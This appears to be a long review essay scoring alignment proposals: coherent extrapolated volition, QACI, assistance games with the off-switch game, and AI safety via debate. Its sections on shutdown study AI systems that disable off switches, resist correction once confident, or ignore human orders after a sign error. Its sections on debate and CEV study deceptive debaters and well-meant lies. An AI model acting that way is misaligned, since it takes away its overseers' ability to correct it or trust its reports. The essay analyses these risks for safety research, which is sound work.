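*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), a 37-page paper, presents one of the best-known proposals in alignment, but like Hinton's speech, it offers a goal without a method. It proposes that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The superintelligence should act only where people's wishes under those conditions agree.

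The proposal, usually shortened to CEV, is meant for programmers who suspect their own values are wrong. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, Yudkowsky gives the example of ancient Greeks building a superintelligence. They might have told it to arrange glorious deaths in battle, and their descendants would have been stuck with that. He wanted a goal that even the Greeks could have used safely.

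### Extrapolation, spread and coherence

Yudkowsky starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond that is actually in box B. Fred has decided on box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolation means working out a person's volition from what one knows about them.

The condition about knowing more is the most straightforward. The condition about being the people we wish we were deals with motives we reject in ourselves. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. The condition about growing up together is there because people change by talking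 to each other, so what Fred would conclude alone is a poor guide to what he would come to want.

Spread is how uncertain the result is. If Fred has a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and nobody can predict whether he will, his volition about the banana is spread. His volition is muddled if he would refuse a banana when he had one and complain when he didn't. Yudkowsky also measures distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. The distance is short for the diamond, because Fred would agree at once. At a long distance, he would find his extrapolated wishes incomprehensible.

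Coherence is strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It differs from a majority vote because a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people could outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose our distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the volitions have too much spread and muddle, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing.

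Yudkowsky called spread, muddle and distance ad hoc and gave no formulas for them. He also called CEV an "initial dynamic", a first procedure meant mainly to find out what humanity would like to replace it with.

### How anyone would notice a mistake

We can check a claim about Fred's volition by opening the boxes, but we can't check one about humanity's, because we would have to meet the wiser people that humanity would have become, and they never exist. Yudkowsky thought there was still a fact for an AI to approximate. For example, an AI might be 99 percent confident that, in a perfect extrapolation, between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on something. But if the true figure were 60 percent, nobody could discover the error, because nobody has the perfect extrapolation.

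People's reactions to the result wouldn't show whether the extrapolation had worked. America in 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, and Yudkowsky thinks something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify us too. When a reader asked what happens if someone disagrees with the CEV, he listed several possibilities: the person may have missed some reasons, may differ from the rest of humanity, or may find fault with anything, or the extrapolation may have gone wrong. Each explanation is reasonable, but together they can explain any complaint, much as Adler's theory could explain any behavior.

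One safeguard Yudkowsky considered was for the programmers to appoint a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge would surely stop an AI that was about to turn everyone into paperclips, but would be much less likely to notice one that gave people's love of freedom slightly too little weight, because there is nothing to compare the result with. The judge might also reject a good outcome, as the ancient Greeks would if they saw a future without glorious deaths in battle.

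Yudkowsky accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent, which would count against the proposal. The AI could vary how far it extrapolated and try one other order of evaluation before giving up. He would also let the programmers try about three definitions of whose volition to extrapolate. Without these limits, people could blame every failure on the procedure and try another. On Arbital he is quicker to blame the procedure, saying that if the answers are incoherent everywhere then "you probably picked a silly way" to extrapolate. He does warn that a project needing a dozen attempts should worry, since the one that finally passed would probably have hidden flaws, the same problem Schneier's client had with his fourth cipher.

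Researchers could test short extrapolations today. They could ask a model to predict what several hundred people will think about a question after learning certain facts and discussing them for a week, then hold the discussions and compare the results. Yudkowsky proposed no such test, and passing it would be only weak evidence that a model could perform the long extrapolations whose results he expects to be incomprehensible.

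### One person with two volitions

The result may also depend on the order in which people reflect. Suppose Ines has no opinion on whether an AI should tell comforting lies. To find out what she thinks, she spends a month with families whose doctors deceived them and a month with dying patients who benefited from a kind lie. The month with the families moves her 2 points toward honesty, and the month with the patients moves her 2 points toward comforting lies, but an experience that conflicts with a view she already holds counts only half as much.

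- Families first: 0 + 2 − 1 = +1, so she opposes the lies.
- Patients first: 0 − 2 + 1 = −1, so she favors them.

In both cases, Ines has learned the same facts and thought for the same time, and she is satisfied with her reasoning. If she met the families first, she thinks the patients were cheated without knowing it, but if she met the patients first, she thinks the families' doctors lied clumsily.

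Ines could be told about this bias and give both months full weight, but then she ends at zero and has no view. Or the AI could try both orders, find that they disagree, report spread, and leave the question of lying open. That is sensible and fits Yudkowsky's definitions. But twenty experiences have more than two quintillion possible orders, and somebody has to decide which are reasonable and how much each should count. Yudkowsky wants the extrapolation done as the person would wish it done, but Ines may have no wishes about this yet, and each later Ines would approve of the route that produced her. Two careful teams could therefore follow his essay and build AIs that disagree about lying, and no observation would show which team was wrong.

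How much this matters depends on how often it happens, and nobody has good evidence about that. Yudkowsky expected much agreement, partly because many disputes rest on factual mistakes, and partly because hatreds cancel out while the wishes of people like Gandhi, who loved everyone, add up. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which treats CEV as a forerunner of its own approach, does not assume that human flourishing has a coherent endpoint.

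### Judging a target by counterexample

Defenders of CEV usually say that it was only ever a target. Yudkowsky wrote that his essay "doesn't say how to do it", in a section of dire warnings that begins with "Don't try this at home." On Arbital he says that CEV is far too hard for anyone's first advanced AI, which should do some limited task instead, but that people could agree in advance to do CEV later. He compares these people to two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program an estimate into an AI, but both might accept an AI that weighed the evidence for itself.

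This is a fair defense against the complaint that CEV has no training method. But a target still fails if there is a counterexample.

Thomas Cederborg found one for a particular way of combining people's volitions. Bostrom had suggested a kind of parliament in which delegates bargain, and if they can't agree, a delegate chosen at random becomes dictator. Suppose that 99 percent of delegates would create a world worth +1 to everyone, and that 1 percent would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. Without a deal, an ordinary delegate can expect

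0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

A deal worth 0 is better than that, so the 1 percent can demand the entire future in exchange for not torturing anybody. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason to reject the random dictator. He added that anyone who might miss the problem, potentially including himself, was not smart enough to implement CEV.

Cederborg could do this because the bargaining rule was definite enough for him to work out what it implied. The rest of CEV is harder to attack. *Position* (2026) objects that an AI following CEV would deceive people if it concluded that idealized humanity approves of some well-meant lies, and proposes standards of honesty that no extrapolated wish could override. A supporter of CEV can answer that if wiser people would approve of the lies, they are fine, and if they wouldn't, CEV doesn't recommend them. The same answer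 works against any terrible outcome a critic describes, so CEV is immune to counterexamples until someone specifies the extrapolation procedure.

To his credit, Yudkowsky didn't always use this answer. In 2004 he called it a real possibility that 80 percent of people would remain selfish after extrapolation and would vote to allow the torture of artificial minds. He refused to prevent this with a list of rights because he expected to get at least three in ten of them wrong. His later remedy is to extrapolate the project's contributors separately and let them accept or reject everyone else's result. If they reject it, the AI tries again without the parts of people's volitions that would disregard others if they had the power, and it shuts down if the contributors reject that too. This might prevent that outcome, but it gives a small group a veto over humanity's wishes, which CEV was supposed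 to avoid.

### Objections from moral philosophy

CEV resembles ideal advisor theories in philosophy, which hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would advise. Their origins go back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. The philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to these theories in 1994, and Luke Muehlhauser and a co-author who posts as crazy88 later asked whether those objections also apply to CEV.

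Sobel's first objection is that your ideal self at thirty and your ideal self at sixty may give different advice. The next two assume that some lives can only be judged by living them. An ideal advisor would have to live many lives, forgetting each before starting the next, and then remember them all. Sobel doubts that the advisor could judge each life fairly, and suspects that the experience might drive it insane. The fourth is that an advisor used to a near-perfect existence might see your life as you would see life after a severe brain injury, and conclude that you would be better off dead.

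Muehlhauser and crazy88 reply that an AI could simulate many versions of a person and let them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This would combine conflicting advice without requiring amnesia. They admit that it does not answer the last objection, that no member of the parliament would have lived every life, and that careless selection could fill it with insane members. They also point out that CEV can tolerate some errors that would ruin a philosophical theory, because it only has to be accurate enough to lead to a good future, while a definition of what is good has to be right in every case.

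Yudkowsky answered in the comments that he needed something a computer could work with. Telling a chess program to make "good moves" is useless, but if it is told to reach a position that the rules count as a win, it could play perfectly with enough computing power, and programmers can start looking for shortcuts. He hoped to describe human volition in a similar way. This is a good standard, but CEV doesn't yet meet it, because nobody has written down a rule that identifies a correct extrapolation.

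### An attempt to write it down

In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson tried to supply such a rule. QACI stands for question-answer counterfactual interval. A person receives a computer file, the question, and later produces another file, the answer. The AI's goal depends on what this person would have answered to a different question, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's possible actions. That answer has to be a mathematical formula, and the AI looks for an action that scores well on it. The imagined person can also ask for further rounds and pass notes to the next one, so a series of short intervals could add up to very long reflection.

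The difficult part is defining "the file" mathematically. Leake and Persson consider every universe that a computer could simulate. In each, they look for pairs of programs in which one reads the file from a complete description of the world and the other rebuilds that description with a different file in its place. They give more weight to simple, fast pairs. They then search the altered world's future for the answer.

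This definition replaces humanity with one person, and replaces "if we knew more" with whatever that person would choose to do. If the person were Ines, the order in which she met the families and the patients would still affect the result, but the definition would at least settle which order counted. That makes it more specific, though still incomplete. Leake and Persson offer two ways of combining scores, a simple average and a bargaining method meant to limit threats like those in Cederborg's example, and mark both as "maybe define this way, but i'm not sure". One reader complained that the post contained a lot of mathematics but little explanation of its purpose. Another made a set of flashcards, which somebody reportedly found easier to understand than the post.

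Even a finished definition would be only half of the plan. The definition assumes an AI that can take a formal goal and pursue it, and Orthogonal, the organization where Leake and Persson did this work, lists designing that AI as a separate task.

### Scores

| Question | Yudkowsky's essay, 2004 | With later work, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism specificity | 1 | 1 |
| Key step | 1 | 1 |
| Testable predictions | 0 | 0 |
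| Adversarial evaluation | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer argument | 0 | 0 |

A stranger could work out what CEV implies for Fred's diamond but would have to guess in harder cases such as Ines's. QACI reduces the guessing, but not enough to score a 2.

On the key step, CEV answers the worry that programmers will give a superintelligence the wrong values and be unable to take them back, but it doesn't explain how to make the machine pursue the right ones. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2004, writing that the hard part was designing a goal system that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. His example was an AI that learns to make people smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He now makes much the same complaint about other people's plans. Hinton's proposal scored 1 for a similarly partial answer.

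The 0 for testable predictions is harsher, because Yudkowsky did say that incoherence would be a failure, but he specified no procedure that anyone could run to look for it. The questions he answered from readers in 2004 were mostly requests for clarification. Cederborg's counterexample is a real attack that succeeded against one version of the proposal, and it and Sobel's objections together justify a 1. Nobody has offered a reason to think that results from present systems would show whether a superintelligence had extrapolated humanity's volition correctly.

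## Assistance games and the off switch

CEV sets a goal for an AI but leaves open how the AI would find out what people want. An assistance game models this process mathematically. The AI has to help a person without initially knowing what the person wants, and has to learn this from what the person does. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has made such games the basis of a plan for controlling AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behavior is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell argues that the machine's uncertainty is crucial to building AI "of arbitrary intelligence" that is provably beneficial. The proofs are correct, but they are about simple models, and most of the dispute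 is over how far their results hold outside those models.

### A reward that only the human knows

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program watches someone act and works out what goal would explain the behavior. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) points out two flaws in using this for alignment. A robot that watches people get their morning coffee may learn to want coffee for itself, when it should want them to have coffee. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they would alone, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee will slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

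Their alternative, which Russell helped develop, is a game for two players, a human and a robot. A parameter, θ, represents what the human wants. It is drawn at the start from a probability distribution, called the prior, that both players know, but only the human sees θ. On each turn both players see the state of the world and act, and both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state, the two actions and θ. The robot therefore gains by learning what the human wants, and the human gains by teaching it, although the reward includes no separate term for learning or teaching.

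Russell illustrated this with office supplies, in slides that the Future of Life Institute (2019) published. A paperclip is worth 49 cents to the human and a staple 51 cents, but the robot knows only that the two values add up to a dollar and considers every split equally likely. The human goes first and can make two staples ($1.02), two paperclips ($0.98) or one of each ($1.00). The robot can then make 90 of either item or 50 of both. Someone working alone would make two staples, but if the human does that here, the robot will infer that staples matter most and make 90 of them, for a total of $46.92. If the human makes one of each, the robot will infer that the two are worth about the same and make 50 of both, for a total of $51.00. The human's first move is then worth two cents less, but the total is $4.08 higher.

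Hadfield-Menell and his coauthors also proved that the best strategies depend only on the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ, which makes the game much easier to solve than most games with hidden information. Solving it was still hard enough that early examples were tiny. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that needs exponentially less computation and doesn't have to assume that the human is perfectly rational.

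### The off-switch game

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about the goal would change this. Their robot has three options when considering an action. It can act at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by announcing the action and waiting for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

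Suppose the action is to throw out some old boxes from a garage. The robot thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the owner wants them gone, which would make the action worth +10, and a 40 percent chance that they contain things she treasures, which would make it worth −20. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

so a robot that couldn't ask would switch itself off. If it defers to an owner who makes the wrong decision with probability e, it gains 10 when the boxes are junk and she correctly approves, and loses 20 when they are precious and she approves by mistake:

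0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e.

This is better than 0 as long as e is below about 0.43, so even an owner who is only slightly more accurate than a coin flip is worth asking. If the robot is more certain, e must be lower for asking to be worthwhile.

| Chance that the owner wants the boxes gone | Acting at once | Deferring | Deferring is best while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 6 − 14e | 0.43 |
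| 0.9 | 7 | 9 − 11e | 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 0.02 |

If the owner never errs, deferring is the best option in every row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad. This is because a rational human stops the robot only when stopping is better for her, and the robot's objective is to do what is better for her.

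A constant error rate is crude, because people tend to be more careful when more is at stake. The off-switch paper therefore also considers a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, E[π′] is the average rate at which that probability rises as the action gets better for her, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If she pressed the switch at random, π′ would be zero and only the loss from overruling would be left. The robot therefore gains by deferring when it is unsure and the human's choices follow her interests closely. In the paper's example of the opposite case, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool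 should not offer the toddler an off switch.

A robot that is less sure than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, so designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In the paper's simulations, this loss of usefulness was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

A serious problem is how reliable people would have to be for an AI to do better by deferring to them. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) imagines an assistant, Rob, deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is equally likely to be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If more than about 1.2 percent of such answers are misleading, Rob does better by not asking. People misspeak, lie and deceive themselves more often than that. Neth also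 distinguishes listening from deferring. At an error rate of 2 percent, if Rob were free to choose after hearing Alice's answer, he would book the hotel even if she said no.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore a probable mistake if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off switch was supposed to protect people who couldn't be sure they had given the machine the right beliefs about what they want.

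The guarantee also requires the human to know enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the AI private information and finds that it sometimes avoids shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational. The AI may know that an action is good but expect the human, who knows less, to forbid it. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can even make the AI defer less.

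### When the robot has learned all it can

The table can also describe one robot over time. As the robot learns more about its owner, it becomes more certain and defers to fewer people. Yudkowsky's objection, the problem of fully updated deference, is that a capable AI will eventually learn all it usefully can about what people want and then have no reason to defer. If the AI can foresee this, it already has a reason to resist shutdown.

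Suppose the robot in the garage can disable its switch, read the owner's letters and decide for itself, with a 1 percent chance of error. By the same formula, this is worth 6 − 0.14 = 5.86, while deferring to an owner who errs 5 percent of the time is worth 5.3. If the robot concludes from the letters that the boxes are junk, it will be about 99.3 percent sure, and would then defer only to someone who errs less than about 1.3 percent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned this limitation. In their game the off switch is the robot's only source of information, and they noted that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

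This would do little harm if the robot read the letters correctly. But suppose its programmers assumed that people don't want anything they haven't touched for two years. The robot would then be most confident that the owner doesn't want the old photographs, which the owner would most want to keep. Further observation would only make it more confident.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) put the objection to Russell and published his replies with Yudkowsky's answers. Russell said that an AI could become certain of something terrible only if its designers had given the truth a probability of zero, which they should never do. With a better prior, he said, the AI would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Waiting and observing are also actions, so the AI would have a reason to ask about them too if they might do harm.

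Yudkowsky answered that the AI doesn't have to be certain before it stops asking. It stops when it no longer expects more evidence to be worth gathering, and it can predict when that will happen. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to state would by then have led the AI far from human values.

Russell also argued that if the AI's idea of human values were off by 0.1 percent, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the possible benefit, probably far more than they could achieve unaided. This is true by definition if the 0.1 percent measures lost benefit. If it measures how much of the description is wrong, a small error could lose much of the benefit. A robot that knows everything the owner cares about except the photographs may still throw out what she would miss most. Goodhart's law is a reason to expect such losses when a powerful system optimizes hard for a nearly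 correct goal.

Russell and Yudkowsky came closer to agreeing on whether learning values is progress. Russell compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of trying to guess the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning human values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he said this is progress toward an AI that never needs correcting, and does nothing to make an AI with a slightly wrong rule accept correction. Astral Codex Ten concluded that their disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

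### When the robot starts from a mistake

People need an off switch most when something else has gone wrong, so the argument for deferring should hold even when there is a programming error. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that it may not. In Carey's game, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. The human knows which value is correct and can tell the robot what to do. But one time in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or +54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human says, because it believes that action is worth more than the safe one in either case.

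The human loses 50 in 5 percent of games, an average loss of 2.5 per game, and can never gain more than 2. Adding an off switch makes no difference because the faulty robot ignores that too. The robot is uncertain about what the human wants and has the right probabilities for it, but nobody thought to make it uncertain about the plus sign.

If the programmers instead force the robot to obey the switch, the human can get 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. That works until the robot finds a way to avoid situations where the human can press the switch. Carey tried rewarding the robot for being shut down. If the reward is large, the robot shuts down even when it is working properly. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects to lose, the robot still avoids the switch whenever it can gain even a trivial amount by doing so.

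Russell and several colleagues suggested a safeguard in which the robot obeys every order for a while and checks whether its model of the human predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey's counterexample is a robot that can't tell two actions apart. It sees the human repeatedly choose what looks like a single action, concludes that its predictions are perfect, and then always performs the worse of the two, so it never shuts down if shutting down is the better action.

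*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that a program can't be sure of learning a reward with the right optimal behavior unless it is exactly right about how its environment works and how much the person discounts the future. It adds that a program that is nearly right about both will presumably learn something similar to the true reward. This gives Russell some support, but the paper presumes this similarity without proving it, and a similar reward may not be good enough for a very powerful system.

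Neth thinks proofs that an AI will defer to people face a dilemma. They can rely on strong assumptions, such as that the AI always updates its beliefs perfectly and reads people's preferences without error, but real systems may not satisfy these. Even perfect updating is probably infeasible, because the calculation is intractable in general. Weaker assumptions would cover more systems, but very little can be proved from them.

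Carey doesn't reject assistance games, and thinks they could include a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if much of the rest of the system is wrong. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a related approach, using a small set of explicit goals to secure obedience in a version of the off-switch game. Both approaches would make deference depend on fewer things going right.

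### Minecraft and language models

For years, researchers had solved only toy assistance games, with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with about 10^400 possible goals. A person builds a house in a small version of the video game Minecraft, and an AI assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain a point for each block that either one correctly places or removes, and both lose a point for each mistake.

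PPO, a standard learning method, failed. The assistant mostly learned that placing blocks loses points, so it did almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped slightly, but the paper warns that such an assistant might learn to stop the person from building so that it could do the work itself. The best version built only about 7 percent of the house.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A separate search program uses these predictions to compare possible moves, much as AlphaZero does in chess. In tests with a simulated human on houses the assistant had never seen, it built 27 percent of the house, and the number of actions the human took fell from 200 to 158.

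Laidlaw and colleagues then used a more realistic simulated human to compare three ways of training an assistant. They based one on autocomplete programs, which predict what a person will do next. Another added further training in which the assistant imitated an expert human helper, as companies do in an early stage of training chatbots.

| Assistant | Human actions | Share of house built by assistant |
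|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people also built houses alone and with different helpers, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the imitation assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. When they removed one wrong block, it often removed similar ones.

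This is good evidence that assistance games can work at a much larger scale than critics expected. It is weaker evidence that they beat the usual way of training chatbots. The imitation assistant learned from only nine recorded sessions of expert help, and the experiment didn't include a comparison with full training on human ratings, because it is hard to rate a single small action, such as one step to the left. More importantly for safety, the game had no off switch. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's prior was roughly right, and the experiment didn't test what happens when the prior is wrong.

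Yudkowsky had also complained that nobody knew how to give this kind of uncertainty to modern AI systems. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial answer. Its method, REVOIR, has a language model list several things a user might mean and weigh them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question and asks it only if the expected improvement is worth the trouble. On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Another language model simulated the users, so real people might be harder to help.

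Ordinary reasoning models, by contrast, asked fewer questions when set to reason for longer. This isn't fully updated deference, since the extra reasoning gave them no new information about the user. But it suggests that more capable models won't necessarily be more willing to ask, and that developers would have to build in that willingness.

### What would count against it

An experiment could refute the claim that AI systems trained in assistance games will accept correction in practice, but not the theorem about the off switch, which is mathematics. If such a system resisted shutdown, defenders of the claim would probably blame the prior, which is an auxiliary assumption.

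A fair test could add a stop button to the Minecraft game and let the assistant disable it. Researchers would train the assistant on houses and then pair it with people who want something else, such as a bridge, or an old ruin left alone. Supporters would have to state beforehand that the assistant's prior was broad enough. If Yudkowsky is right, the assistant should disable the button more often the longer it has watched, as it becomes wrongly sure of the plan, whereas if Russell is right, it should keep letting people stop it. If the assistant disabled the button more and more often under a prior that supporters had approved, that would be strong evidence against the approach.

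### Scores

| Question | First papers, 2016 | With later work, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism specificity | 1 | 2 |
| Key step | 1 | 1 |
| Testable predictions | 1 | 1 |
| Adversarial evaluation | 0 | 1 |
| Transfer argument | 1 | 1 |

In 2016, someone outside the project could have solved the small games exactly, but for anything realistic would have had to guess the prior and the model of human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues have since published their code, and REVOIR is a procedure for language models, so the specificity score rises to 2.

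The off-switch game gives a real reason why a machine might accept shutdown. But *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the result assumes the AI is already trying to serve a human's interests, and getting an AI to do that is an open problem. In Carey's plus-sign example, the result fails even though the AI is trying to serve those interests.

The 2016 work made one risky prediction, that people will teach a robot instead of acting as they would alone, but this doesn't concern shutdown. AssistanceZero could have lost its comparisons, but they measured only helpfulness and didn't test shutdown either. Carey, Neth and Yudkowsky have publicly attacked the proposal with some success, but their attacks were theoretical and had no agreed rules.

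"The Off-Switch Game" states that its result carries over only if the AI remains uncertain about what people want and people are good at choosing what they want. Nobody has yet measured whether that uncertainty lasts long enough to keep assistance-game systems at different levels of capability deferring to people.

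## Debate between AI systems

Assistance games depend on people being good at choosing what they want, which is hard when they can't judge the AI's work. A programmer may want safe code but be unable to tell whether 5,000 lines of it are safe. An AI that learns from the programmer's approval will then learn to write code that looks safe, whether or not it is. To help people judge such work, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggests having two copies of a model argue about the answer in front of a human judge. Training rewards the copy that the judge prefers.

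Researchers have since tested debate, found a serious flaw in it and redesigned it. They still disagree about its key step, getting reliable verdicts from judges who make mistakes.

### The rules of the game

Both copies of the model see the question and give an answer, and their answers can be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. Whatever one copy gains, the other loses. After training, developers can ask the model for an answer without a debate, because it should have learned that false answers lose.

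Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate before a judge where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing to add that would change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, because each side attacks the other's weakest point. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she loses, because Bob has already beaten her original answer.

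Irving and his coauthors compared debate to the board game Go. A novice can't tell whether a champion program has made a good move, but can watch another copy of the program try to exploit any weakness in it, and count the score at the end.

The design depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, both debaters' best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Otherwise, training will reward the better liar. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) leaves the claim to be tested by experiment and gives some theoretical reasons to hope it is true.

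### What the comparison with complexity classes assumes

The main theoretical argument for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much time and memory a computer needs to solve them. In this argument, a program stands in for the human judge and has to finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, the program can solve the problems in the class P. If an AI gives it solutions to check, it can handle the class NP, which includes problems like large Sudoku puzzles, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. If two AIs argue perfectly for many rounds, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE almost certainly includes many problems far outside NP.

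Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can do this. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. She has to give a count for each half, and says 15 below 50 and 11 above. Since the total is wrong, at least one of these counts must be wrong, and her opponent, Bob, points to the second. Alice splits that range again, and after at most seven splits they are arguing about a single number, perhaps 91, which Alice says is prime. The judge finds that 91 is 7 times 13, and Alice loses. For a billion numbers, the debate would take about 30 splits, and the judge would still have to check just one number and do some addition.

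The complexity result for debate assumes that the judge is a program that never gets the last small question wrong, that the debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that training finds this perfect play. Irving and colleagues stressed that such results are only analogies. They thought there must be some level of judging ability above which only the debaters' abilities limit debate, but they didn't know whether people reach it.

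They worried in particular about belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion already seems true. Their suggested remedies included taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and training people to judge better. Because human time is expensive, they also proposed training a model to predict the judges' verdicts, though it would presumably learn the judges' biases too.

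### The image game

In the first experiment, the judge and both debaters were programs, and they used no language. The judge had learned to recognize handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. The debaters saw the whole image. One named the right digit and the other a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They couldn't lie about a pixel, but the dishonest debater could pick misleading ones.

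| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar names a digit first | Honest side wins, liar can change story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The third column counts an image as a win for the honest side only if that side beat all nine possible lies about it. The last column shows how much the honest side gains when the liar has to commit to one lie.

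This test could have gone badly for debate, so it is real evidence, though only about a toy problem. When the judge saw random pixels, its mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits, but the lies that worked in debate were mostly about 8s and 9s, especially passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because debaters could reveal only bright pixels, so the honest side couldn't show a dark spot where an 8 would have had a stroke. Even if that rule was the cause, the lying debaters had still found where this judge was reliably wrong, which is an early warning.

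The paper also describes an informal game in which people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal a single pixel. Lying was extremely difficult. A liar, told that a spot was the cat's green eye, might say it was a blade of grass, but would then have to explain why there was no green above or below it. The paper acknowledges that a skeptic could accept this and still doubt that debate would work for complicated moral questions.

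### Debates about stories

No model in 2018 reasoned better than people in general, so "AI safety via debate" proposed using debaters who knew more than the judge instead of debaters who reasoned better. In most later experiments, the debaters have read a story that the judge hasn't.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), the debaters were people with experience in competitive debating. Judges answered 84 percent of questions correctly after a debate and 74 percent after a "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that may be wrong. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, reported that debate also left judges better calibrated, meaning their confidence was closer to how often they were right.

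*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used language models as the debaters. With debate, accuracy rose from 60 to 88 percent for human judges and from 48 to 76 percent for weaker models acting as judges. Accuracy also rose when the debaters were more persuasive. It should have fallen if persuasive skill helped liars more than honest debaters.

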